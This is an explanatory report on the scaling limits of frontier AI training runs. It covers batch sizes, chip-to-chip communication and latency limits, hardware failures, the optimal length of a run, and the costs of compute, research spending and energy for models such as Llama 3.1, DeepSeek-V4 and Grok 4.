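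McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls, and that for a given loss it doesn't depend on model size. This is why developers increase the batch size during a run. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B at 4 million tokens per step, soon doubled that, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens.

It is less clear how the critical batch size grows from one generation of models to the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that it should be inversely proportional to the part of the loss that training can still remove. Combined with the Chinchilla formula, this implies that it grows as training compute to the power of 1/6, so a hundred times the compute would allow a batch 2.2 times as large. DeepSeek researchers reported an exponent of 0.33 in 2024, which would allow a batch 4.6 times as large, although they had trained many of their models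 well past the Chinchilla optimum.

Recent batch sizes have grown faster than either rule predicts. *Dion3* reports that Kimi K2 trained with 67 million tokens per step, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models reached 75.5 million and 94.4 million. Both V4 models used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so compute alone can't explain the increase. They are mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon, and either of these features might make large batches more useful. Developers may also knowingly exceed the critical batch size to save time, so their choices don't show what it is. Larger batches do reduce the number of steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed roughly 350,000, compared with about 1.2 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

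### When data movement becomes the bottleneck

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could get before these methods stop working. They modelled a simplified network made up only of large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in a language model. They then used a program to search for the fastest way to divide the training of a given model over a given number of chips, and for the smallest cluster that could finish within three months.

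The first limit comes from the size of the pieces. When a chip multiplies two square blocks of numbers with side d, the arithmetic grows with d³ but the data it has to move grows only with d². Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so smaller blocks need more data per operation. An H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic can perform about 300 multiplications, each with its addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. With blocks smaller than about 900 by 900, it is idle part of the time, waiting for data. Links between chips are slower than memory, so the same limit is stricter for data sent between chips.

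Larger models have larger matrices, so they can keep more chips busy, but not enough to hold training time constant as compute grows. If the length of the run is fixed, the number of chips has to grow in proportion to the training compute. The number of chips that can be kept busy grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, assuming that the batch size and the number of layers grow at similar rates. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of parameters grows only with the square root of compute. A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time, but has enough work to keep only about ten times as many fully occupied.

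In the simulations, once a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilization on H100s falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Finishing such a run in three months would take over 6 million H100s at the speed Meta achieved. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because a server's arithmetic speed tripled from the A100 to the H100 while its network speed only doubled. Beyond this threshold, adding chips still shortens training, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization then falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would make training around five times as fast.

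### The latency limit

The second limit is a minimum time per training step, which adding chips can't reduce. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds, and so does sending a result to another chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the two together take 9 microseconds. In their model, each layer requires two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and these must happen one after another. A network with 100 layers therefore needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per step.

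About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run would process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and under these assumptions no larger run could finish in three months.

This is far from anything developers do today. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers and about 1.2 million steps, the same calculation gives a minimum of about an hour and a half, compared with the 68 days from the run-time formula.

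### What would move the limits

Faster hardware would help most if it both reduced delays and sped up the connections between chips. In the simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raises the first limit only to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every chip at the speed that Nvidia's NVLink provides within a server raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects might extend efficient training by at most a factor of a hundred. That is hard to reconcile with the last result, though they call its assumptions perhaps unrealistically optimistic. They note that specialised networks already on sale in 2024 could support runs of around 10³⁰ FLOP.

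Better algorithms could matter more. Both limits grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so larger batches and models with fewer, wider layers would raise them. If the critical batch size grew with an exponent of 0.33, the first limit would rise to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Both limits also grow with the square of the time allowed, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one.

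The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used one-fortieth of the compute at the first limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit around the end of 2027 and the latency limit in about 2032. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed slightly slower growth and expected developers to reach the two limits in about three and seven years, which gives nearly the same dates.

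The first date is probably too early. It is based on H100s with ordinary networking and a batch of roughly 4 million tokens for a model with 100 layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and a batch 24 times larger. Putting its figures into the paper's formula, including the penalty for a mixture-of-experts design, raises both limits about fiftyfold, which would delay reaching them by more than two years. This estimate is rough because the formula is very sensitive to its inputs and a much bigger model would probably need more layers. Money may become the tighter constraint anyway, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

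### Failures

The calculation so far assumes, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do, that chips never fail. In the usual, synchronous form of training, every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next. If one chip fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions to the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance and changes to the run, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The individual chips were quite reliable, because across 16,384 chips this rate averages out to one unexpected interruption per chip about every six years. Automatic recovery handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three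 times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. At 90%, the 68 days from the formula would become 75.

By Reddi's rule, a cluster's average time between failures is one server's average divided by the number of servers. The rate also depends heavily on the equipment. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 of Meta's GPUs. Under Reddi's rule, a job 16 times larger on the same equipment would fail every half hour, so the Llama 3 cluster was several times more reliable per chip.

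Failures waste the most time on very large clusters, because they are more frequent and each one takes longer to fix. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting the chips takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Tripling the number of chips would therefore increase useful work by only about 40%.

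One remedy for chip failures uses data parallelism. The cluster is divided into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group stops and restarts while the others keep training. The returning group copies the latest parameters from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which it has the same parameters as the rest. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80%.

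Groups drop in and out, so the amount of data per step varies, which might harm the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on quality, but they tested this on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

Some faults don't stop the run. Salpekar and colleagues describe a faulty machine that corrupted 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters without any error message, and finding the cause of such problems took them hours to days. Training can also go wrong on healthy hardware. DeepSeek had sudden jumps in the loss during the V4 runs, and they came back after it returned to an earlier checkpoint. It eventually prevented further jumps by changing how the model assigns tokens to experts whenever one occurred. This slowed training by about 20% while it was active, but the overall slowdown was negligible because DeepSeek used it only for short periods.

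Failures would be a much bigger problem for the runs that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider. With 6 million chips and the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues expect, a chip would fail about every 17 seconds. If a group took ten minutes to restart, about 35 failures would be under repair at any moment, and a cluster of 10 to 20 groups would rarely have even one group intact. Developers would need hundreds of groups or far more reliable hardware.

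### Training in more than one place

A cluster of over 100,000 GPUs doesn't fit into one building, so Meta connected several neighbouring ones. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building, so that only the gradients exchanged at the end of each step have to travel between buildings.

The same arrangement could in principle connect distant sites. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B at two sites, each with half of the copies, each site would have had to send the other a gradient for all 405 billion parameters at every step, or 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Doing this within a six-second step would have required a connection of about 2 terabits per second in each direction. DeepSeek halved the volume of most of its gradient traffic by storing each number in two bytes,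 and a similar saving here would reduce the requirement to around 1 terabit per second.

Distance itself would hardly matter at this scale, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. It would matter near the latency limit, where a whole step takes 3.6 milliseconds, less than the signal's travel time.

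## Why do developers not train one model for years?

A cluster that can work on a model for two months could also work on it for two years and do twelve times as much computation. A longer run also needs fewer chips for the same total computation, which avoids some of the problems of very large clusters. But the chips and training methods would go out of date before the run finished, and a competitor who started later could overtake the developer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to calculate how long a run is worth continuing.

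### Waiting for better chips

Imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. It buys its chips on the day the run starts and uses them until the deadline. With an early start the chips have more time to work, and with a late start the same money buys better chips. Suppose the computation per second that a dollar buys grows at a rate g. Chips bought L years before the deadline are then worse than those on sale at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL), so the total computation is proportional to

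L × e^(−gL)

Starting slightly earlier raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/L and lowers the second at a rate of g. The gain outweighs the loss while the run is short, and the two cancel when

L = 1/g

Here g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used g = 0.281, which means doubling every two and a half years, so the best training length came out at 3.6 years.

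Astronomers had found the same result long before. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked when a researcher would do better to buy a computer later. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g equal to 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year and then runs the calculation on a new one for 26 months.

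### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Training methods improve as well. If a developer has to settle on a method at the start, waiting brings both better chips and a better way to use them, so the growth rates add up:

L = 1/(g_hardware + g_algorithms)

Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress, 0.541, from a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Including this rate cut the best length of a training run to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing faster, at a rate of 1.03, so a developer who spends everything on the first day also has a reason to wait for more money. Adding all three rates gives a best length of 6.5 months.

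A developer can also add chips during a run by saving the model and resuming on a larger cluster. If algorithms stay the same, rising budgets then give no reason to delay the start. Money that arrives in June buys the same chips, which run until the same deadline, whether training began in January or March. The developer has to weigh better chips against more training time only for the money available at the start, so the best length returns to 3.6 years.

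Budgets matter again once algorithms improve, as Epoch AI worked out in an addition to the article in May 2026. An early start commits all the chips to an old method, including those that the developer buys later. With the rates of 2022, the results are:

| What improves over time | All chips bought at the start | Chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | – |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | – |
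| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

### The updated estimate

Epoch AI has since updated the rates. It now puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and the growth of hardware price-performance at 1.35-fold, which gives

L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms. At sixfold a year the best length would be 5.7 months, and at twofold about a year. The estimates of 16-fold and more would bring it below four months, but they are a poor guide for a developer trying to build the best model yet.

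The update leaves out budget growth because developers can add new chips during a run. Under Epoch's own later equation, this omission is justified only if algorithms do not improve or if a run can adopt better ones partway through. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, the equation with the new rates gives a maximum useful run length of about 6.4 months.

How much does a developer lose by choosing another length? Using the simpler formula, this is how much computation a run achieves by the deadline, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms:

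| Length of the run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 3 years | 17% |

The calculation is therefore a strong argument against runs of several years, and a very weak one for nine months over six.

Actual runs are still shorter than the optimum but are getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). If this continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

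That trend implies runs of about five months by the end of 2025, but there is little public evidence of runs that long. Llama 3.1 405B and the three smaller open models with published chip-hours each took about two months to train, though the smaller ones used far less compute than the models in Epoch's trend.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

Developers probably do not use the calculation in *The Longest Training Run* to decide how long to train a model, at least not deliberately. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the calculation with 95 past runs. It began with 746 runs, but most had no recorded length. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. This exceeded the strictest limit tested, 5.4 months, but not the others, which were 9.1, 10.0 and 42.6 months. The post describes this as weak support for the calculation,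 since many other theories would also fit the data.

The longest training run appears to be that of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 180 days of training, or 4,320 hours. Restarts and returns to earlier versions spread those days over almost ten months, so in calendar time OpenAI Five also exceeded the 9.1-month limit.

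The post mainly criticizes two assumptions that it considers false. The first is that chips improve smoothly. New generations arrive every one to two years, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. The second is that developers use the newest chips, which they often didn't. The average run used a GPU that had been on the market for two and a half years and gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. If developers were accepting worse chips in order to train for longer, longer runs would tend to use worse chips, but they didn't.

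This is a serious problem for the version of the calculation in which only chips improve. It matters much less for the updated version, where hardware accounts for about a fifth of the total growth rate. If chips didn't improve at all, the best length for a training run would rise only from 8.6 months to 10.9.

The other assumption is that chips have no use after the run. A developer can train its next model on them or rent them out, so buying many chips for a short run costs less than the calculation implies. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, they would do best to wait until the last moment and train on an enormous cluster, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged. The limited supply of chips and the critical batch size rule out this extreme, but the optimal run should still be shorter than the calculated one, so the calculation can serve as an upper limit.

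The post concludes, with more than 95% confidence, that the calculation doesn't describe how researchers chose run lengths in the past. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, told the post's authors that progress in chips and algorithms is too hard to predict to plan around. This is good evidence about ordinary research projects but weaker evidence about frontier developers. The post repeated its analysis for larger runs, but it counted any run above 10²⁰ FLOP as large, and Chinchilla used almost 6,000 times that.

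Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. According to the 2022 article, this could happen even if no developer calculates the best length for a run. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the one whose run was closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute.

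Sevilla's account of the motives is plausible because the gains from training longer shrink quickly. Training Chinchilla for twice as long would have lowered its loss by less than 0.02, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Meanwhile, competitors keep releasing models. Epoch AI says OpenAI had very little time to develop GPT-5, partly because competition threatened its revenue.

### What happens when runs stop getting longer

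Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. In that analysis, run length grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These factors multiply, so Epoch compares their logarithms, and run length accounts for 0.43 of the total of 1.29. If runs stopped getting longer while the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

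To avoid such a slowdown, developers would need more chips or better ones. Compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year. While runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, chips have to supply about a 3.6-fold increase, but if runs stopped lengthening, chips would have to supply the full fivefold. The largest sites are growing more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by spreading a run over several sites or by giving it a larger share of the chips they already have.

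### Extending a model in stages

The calculation covers a single run with a fixed method. A developer could also keep one model for years and extend it in stages, using newer chips and algorithms each time. If developers could apply every algorithmic improvement to the model during training, better hardware would be the only reason to delay starting, and the best length for a run would be 3.3 years even at the updated rates.

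Some improvements are easy to adopt during a training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose developers changed the mixture of training data partway through training on 15 trillion tokens. They needed only 1,000 steps of gradually rising learning rate to stabilise the model. Changes to the network's structure are harder. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit to a long and costly run.

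OpenAI Five shows both the advantages and the drawbacks of extending a model. Its developers changed the network, its inputs and the training code more than twenty times, using a procedure they called surgery. Where possible, they converted the old parameters so that the new network behaved exactly as the old one had, and then continued training. This let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. Afterwards they trained a new system from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and about 20% of the resources used for the original, and the new system won 98% of its games against the old one. The developers arrived at the final design only by working on the original, so this result doesn't mean they should have started from scratch earlier.

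Developers of language models also build on finished models. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. The coding model Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, another finished model. Its developers continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

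Developers can even enlarge a trained model, for example by copying some of its layers or adding experts. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) tests both methods on mixture-of-experts models, including one that grows from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained from scratch and then enlarged. In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) grew a small model to about 119 billion parameters in four stages, on a single server with eight GPUs. However, Shravan reports no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model of the same size trained from scratch, so the result shows that such growth is possible but not how good the final model is.

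Discarding an old frontier model usually wastes little computation. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a run from two years ago used only 4% as much as a new one, and reusing it could save at most 4% of the new run's computation. If growth slowed to 2.4-fold a year, reusing a two-year-old run could save up to 17%, and developers would have more reason to keep the old model.

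## What do the chips and the electricity cost?

Published figures for the cost of training a model vary widely, partly because they cover different expenses. A figure may be the price of renting the chips for the final run, the value a developer's own chips lose during that run, the price of the whole cluster, or a research budget that includes experiments and failed runs.

### Four prices for one model

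DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, which drew wide attention because leading American developers were spending hundreds of millions. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the run's 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It notes in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones come onto the market. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, treat this loss as the cost of the run:

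cost = value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value, based on how fast new chips improve. Applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3 requires a price per chip. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. At that price, a chip loses $1.83 of value per hour. Electricity adds about 16 cents if a kilowatt-hour costs 12.5 cents, so owning and running a chip costs about $1.99 per hour, close to DeepSeek's assumed rent.

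Buying all 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster at $50,000 each would cost about $100 million. The developer needs that money before training starts, but the chips remain useful afterwards. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. In that time a cluster could repeat a two-month run more than twenty times. Chips too old to train frontier models can still run finished ones.

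DeepSeek's research budget is not public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took between 10% and 23% of what three other companies spent on computing for research and development. If DeepSeek was similar, it spent between $25 million and $58 million on R&D computing for a model like V3.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, a figure it derived from xAI's often vague public statements. It calculated the cost in two ways, from rental rates of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and from the chips' depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Completing that many chip-hours in 90 days would take 114,000 H100s.

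| What the figure counts | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | $5.6 million | $490 million |
| Lost hardware value plus electricity | $5.5 million | $490 million |
| Buying the cluster, at $50,000 per chip | $100 million | $5.7 billion |
| Research computing, if the final run was 10% to 23% of it | $25–58 million | $2.2–5.1 billion |

The last two rows are rough, but they show how misleading a comparison can be. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the price of an American company's cluster makes DeepSeek look about a thousand times cheaper. On a like-for-like basis, V3 cost about a ninetieth as much as Grok 4 and used about a 150th of the compute.

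For models released up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as estimates based on owning the chips, which count lost hardware value plus electricity. They think the rental estimates were too high, since large developers either owned their chips or had private deals. They estimate by the ownership method that training GPT-4 cost $40 million, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

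According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The estimate again multiplies chip-hours by a rental price, here $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Infobae doesn't say who made the estimate, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* also gives the number of chips as 100,000.

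### What else developers spend money on

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Just under $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million.

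One company in one year is limited evidence, so Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. They took the research spending from the filings. They estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting each model's estimated FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars, and they matched each period of spending to the models released a quarter later.

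| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a big run.

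Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run. Denain and Wu's ratio for OpenAI is higher, at ten, partly because they count a company's whole research programme, including basic research and models it never released. But their ratio still suggests that estimates of the cost of developing a frontier model have been too low.

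Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

If OpenAI had skipped every final training run in 2024, it would have saved about a tenth of what it spent on research computing, or a bit more, since some experiments exist only to prepare for a final run. Most of the money went on finding out what to train and how, which weakens the claim that retraining is what makes AI development so expensive.

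Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4.

Anthropic's recent filing for a stock market listing gives the best view of a leading developer's current spending. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that it spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic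 does not disclose the cost of its final training runs. Its revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, so a half-billion-dollar run is no longer a large expense for a company of this kind.

### How fast costs are rising

Cottier and colleagues were the first to measure the trend in detail. They selected 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and estimated what each cost to train in hardware depreciation and electricity. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that a training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027, starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023.

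On average, 44% of the cost was for the AI chips, 29% for the rest of the servers, 17% for the network between servers and 9% for energy.

Epoch AI's dashboard shows faster growth than Cottier and colleagues estimated, at 3.5-fold a year. The dashboard doesn't explain the difference, but some of it probably comes from the estimated cost of Google's TPUs. Google designs these chips itself and doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost, partly from the cost of manufacturing comparable chips. Without the models trained on TPUs, their estimate was 3.0-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes the dashboard's newer figure. Training compute has also grown faster since 2020 than the roughly fourfold a year that Epoch used to report for the longer period.

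A simple check is to compare individual models. Epoch AI's table of training costs, in 2023 dollars, lists $2 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for Grok 4. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, costs grew 2.9-fold a year, about midway between the two rates.

Infobae's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is $500 million to $1 billion. If that is right, the old forecast has been fairly accurate. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 would give about $830 million in September 2026, which is within that range, while growth of 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4 would give about $2 billion. A single model's estimate, based on rental prices, can't show that cost growth has slowed, but it does make 3.5-fold look high for the past year.

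The difference between the two rates matters more in longer projections. If costs grow from Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, a frontier run in mid-2030 would cost $39 billion at the lower rate and $257 billion at the higher one.

### Why cheaper chips don't reduce the bill

According to Epoch AI, the amount of AI chip performance a dollar buys, after inflation, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, somewhat faster than earlier estimates of 1.3 to 1.4. There was almost no gain until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.

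But frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so spending has to grow by about

5 / 1.49 = 3.4

times a year to pay for it. This is close to Epoch AI's 3.5. A developer with a constant budget would get 7 times as much compute after five years, while one that kept up with the trend would have 3,125 times as much.

Rapid improvement also costs chip owners money, because their old chips lose value faster. At an improvement rate of 1.49-fold a year, the $50,000 chip in the earlier example loses $2.28 of value per hour instead of $1.83.

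Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that spending can keep growing at this rate for a few years. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If the top two had 20% of it and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. To keep computing power growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

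If investment stopped growing, developers could still train new models, but compute would increase by less from each model to the next. Chips would continue to improve, and constant investment would add to the stock of chips for years.

### The error OpenAI left in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that retraining the model to correct a known flaw was not feasible because of the cost. OpenAI had tried to remove passages from the training data that also appeared in the tests used to evaluate the model, but a bug in the filter left some of them in. OpenAI kept the model and analysed how much the overlap had affected its scores.

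For a model of that size, this reason no longer holds. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilization, that is

3.1 × 10²³ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) = 218,000 chip-hours

or $440,000 at $2 per hour. With the wider ranges of utilization and price that Denain and Wu use, it comes to between $0.4 million and $1.7 million. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's would finish in four and a half days. OpenAI's average spending on research computing in 2024 would have covered the lower figure in under an hour.

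The largest models are still too expensive to retrain from scratch to correct a mistake. Repeating the Grok 4 run would cost another $490 million and occupy a huge cluster for weeks or months. But the size at which a model becomes too expensive to retrain keeps rising.

### The energy for one run

The energy a run uses is the number of chip-hours times the power of each chip, with allowances for everything else in the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 goes like this:

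| Step | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | – |
| Maximum power of an H100 | 0.7 kilowatts | 172 GWh |
| Average draw during training, relative to the maximum | 0.75 | 129 GWh |
| Other equipment, such as processors and network switches | × 2.03 | 262 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI estimates the total electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The chips account for only about 40% of that, which agrees with the share Epoch found in a separate study of data centres. An estimate that counted only the chips would therefore be far too low.

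*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1.29 GWh of electricity, which is the figure usually cited. This corresponds to about 3.5 million hours on V100 GPUs, at 330 watts per GPU including its share of the rest of the server, plus another 10% for running the building.

Training Grok 4 took about 240 times as much energy as training GPT-3 but 1,600 times as much compute, so the energy per operation fell to about a seventh in five years. This is roughly what we would expect from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 5.6 over the same period.

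*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the 310 GWh for Grok 4's training run to all the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including fuel for cars and factories. The same amount would supply about 29,000 American homes with electricity for a year. This is small on a national scale. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of all electricity. Grok 4's run would be less than a thousandth of the data centres' total.

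Electricity was a small part of the cost of the training run. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, it cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. A developer that could afford the chips could have paid twice as much for electricity without much trouble.

The price of electricity leaves out some effects on other people. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and used 750 million litres of water. xAI powered its Memphis site with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky notes that nitrogen dioxide, which worsens lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

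### Power limits how fast a run can go

Energy is a total, measured in units such as gigawatt-hours, while power is the rate at which a site uses it, measured in gigawatts (GW). A developer can buy more energy by running for longer, but the power available at any moment depends on the site's generators, grid connection and cooling. This sets a minimum length for the run:

shortest time = energy needed / power available

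Grok 4's 310 GWh training run would take 86 days at an average of 150 megawatts (0.15 GW). It would take 43 days at 300 megawatts and 13 days at one gigawatt, if the developer had enough chips and could keep them all busy. An H100 at full load needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site can run at most about 59,000 of them at once.

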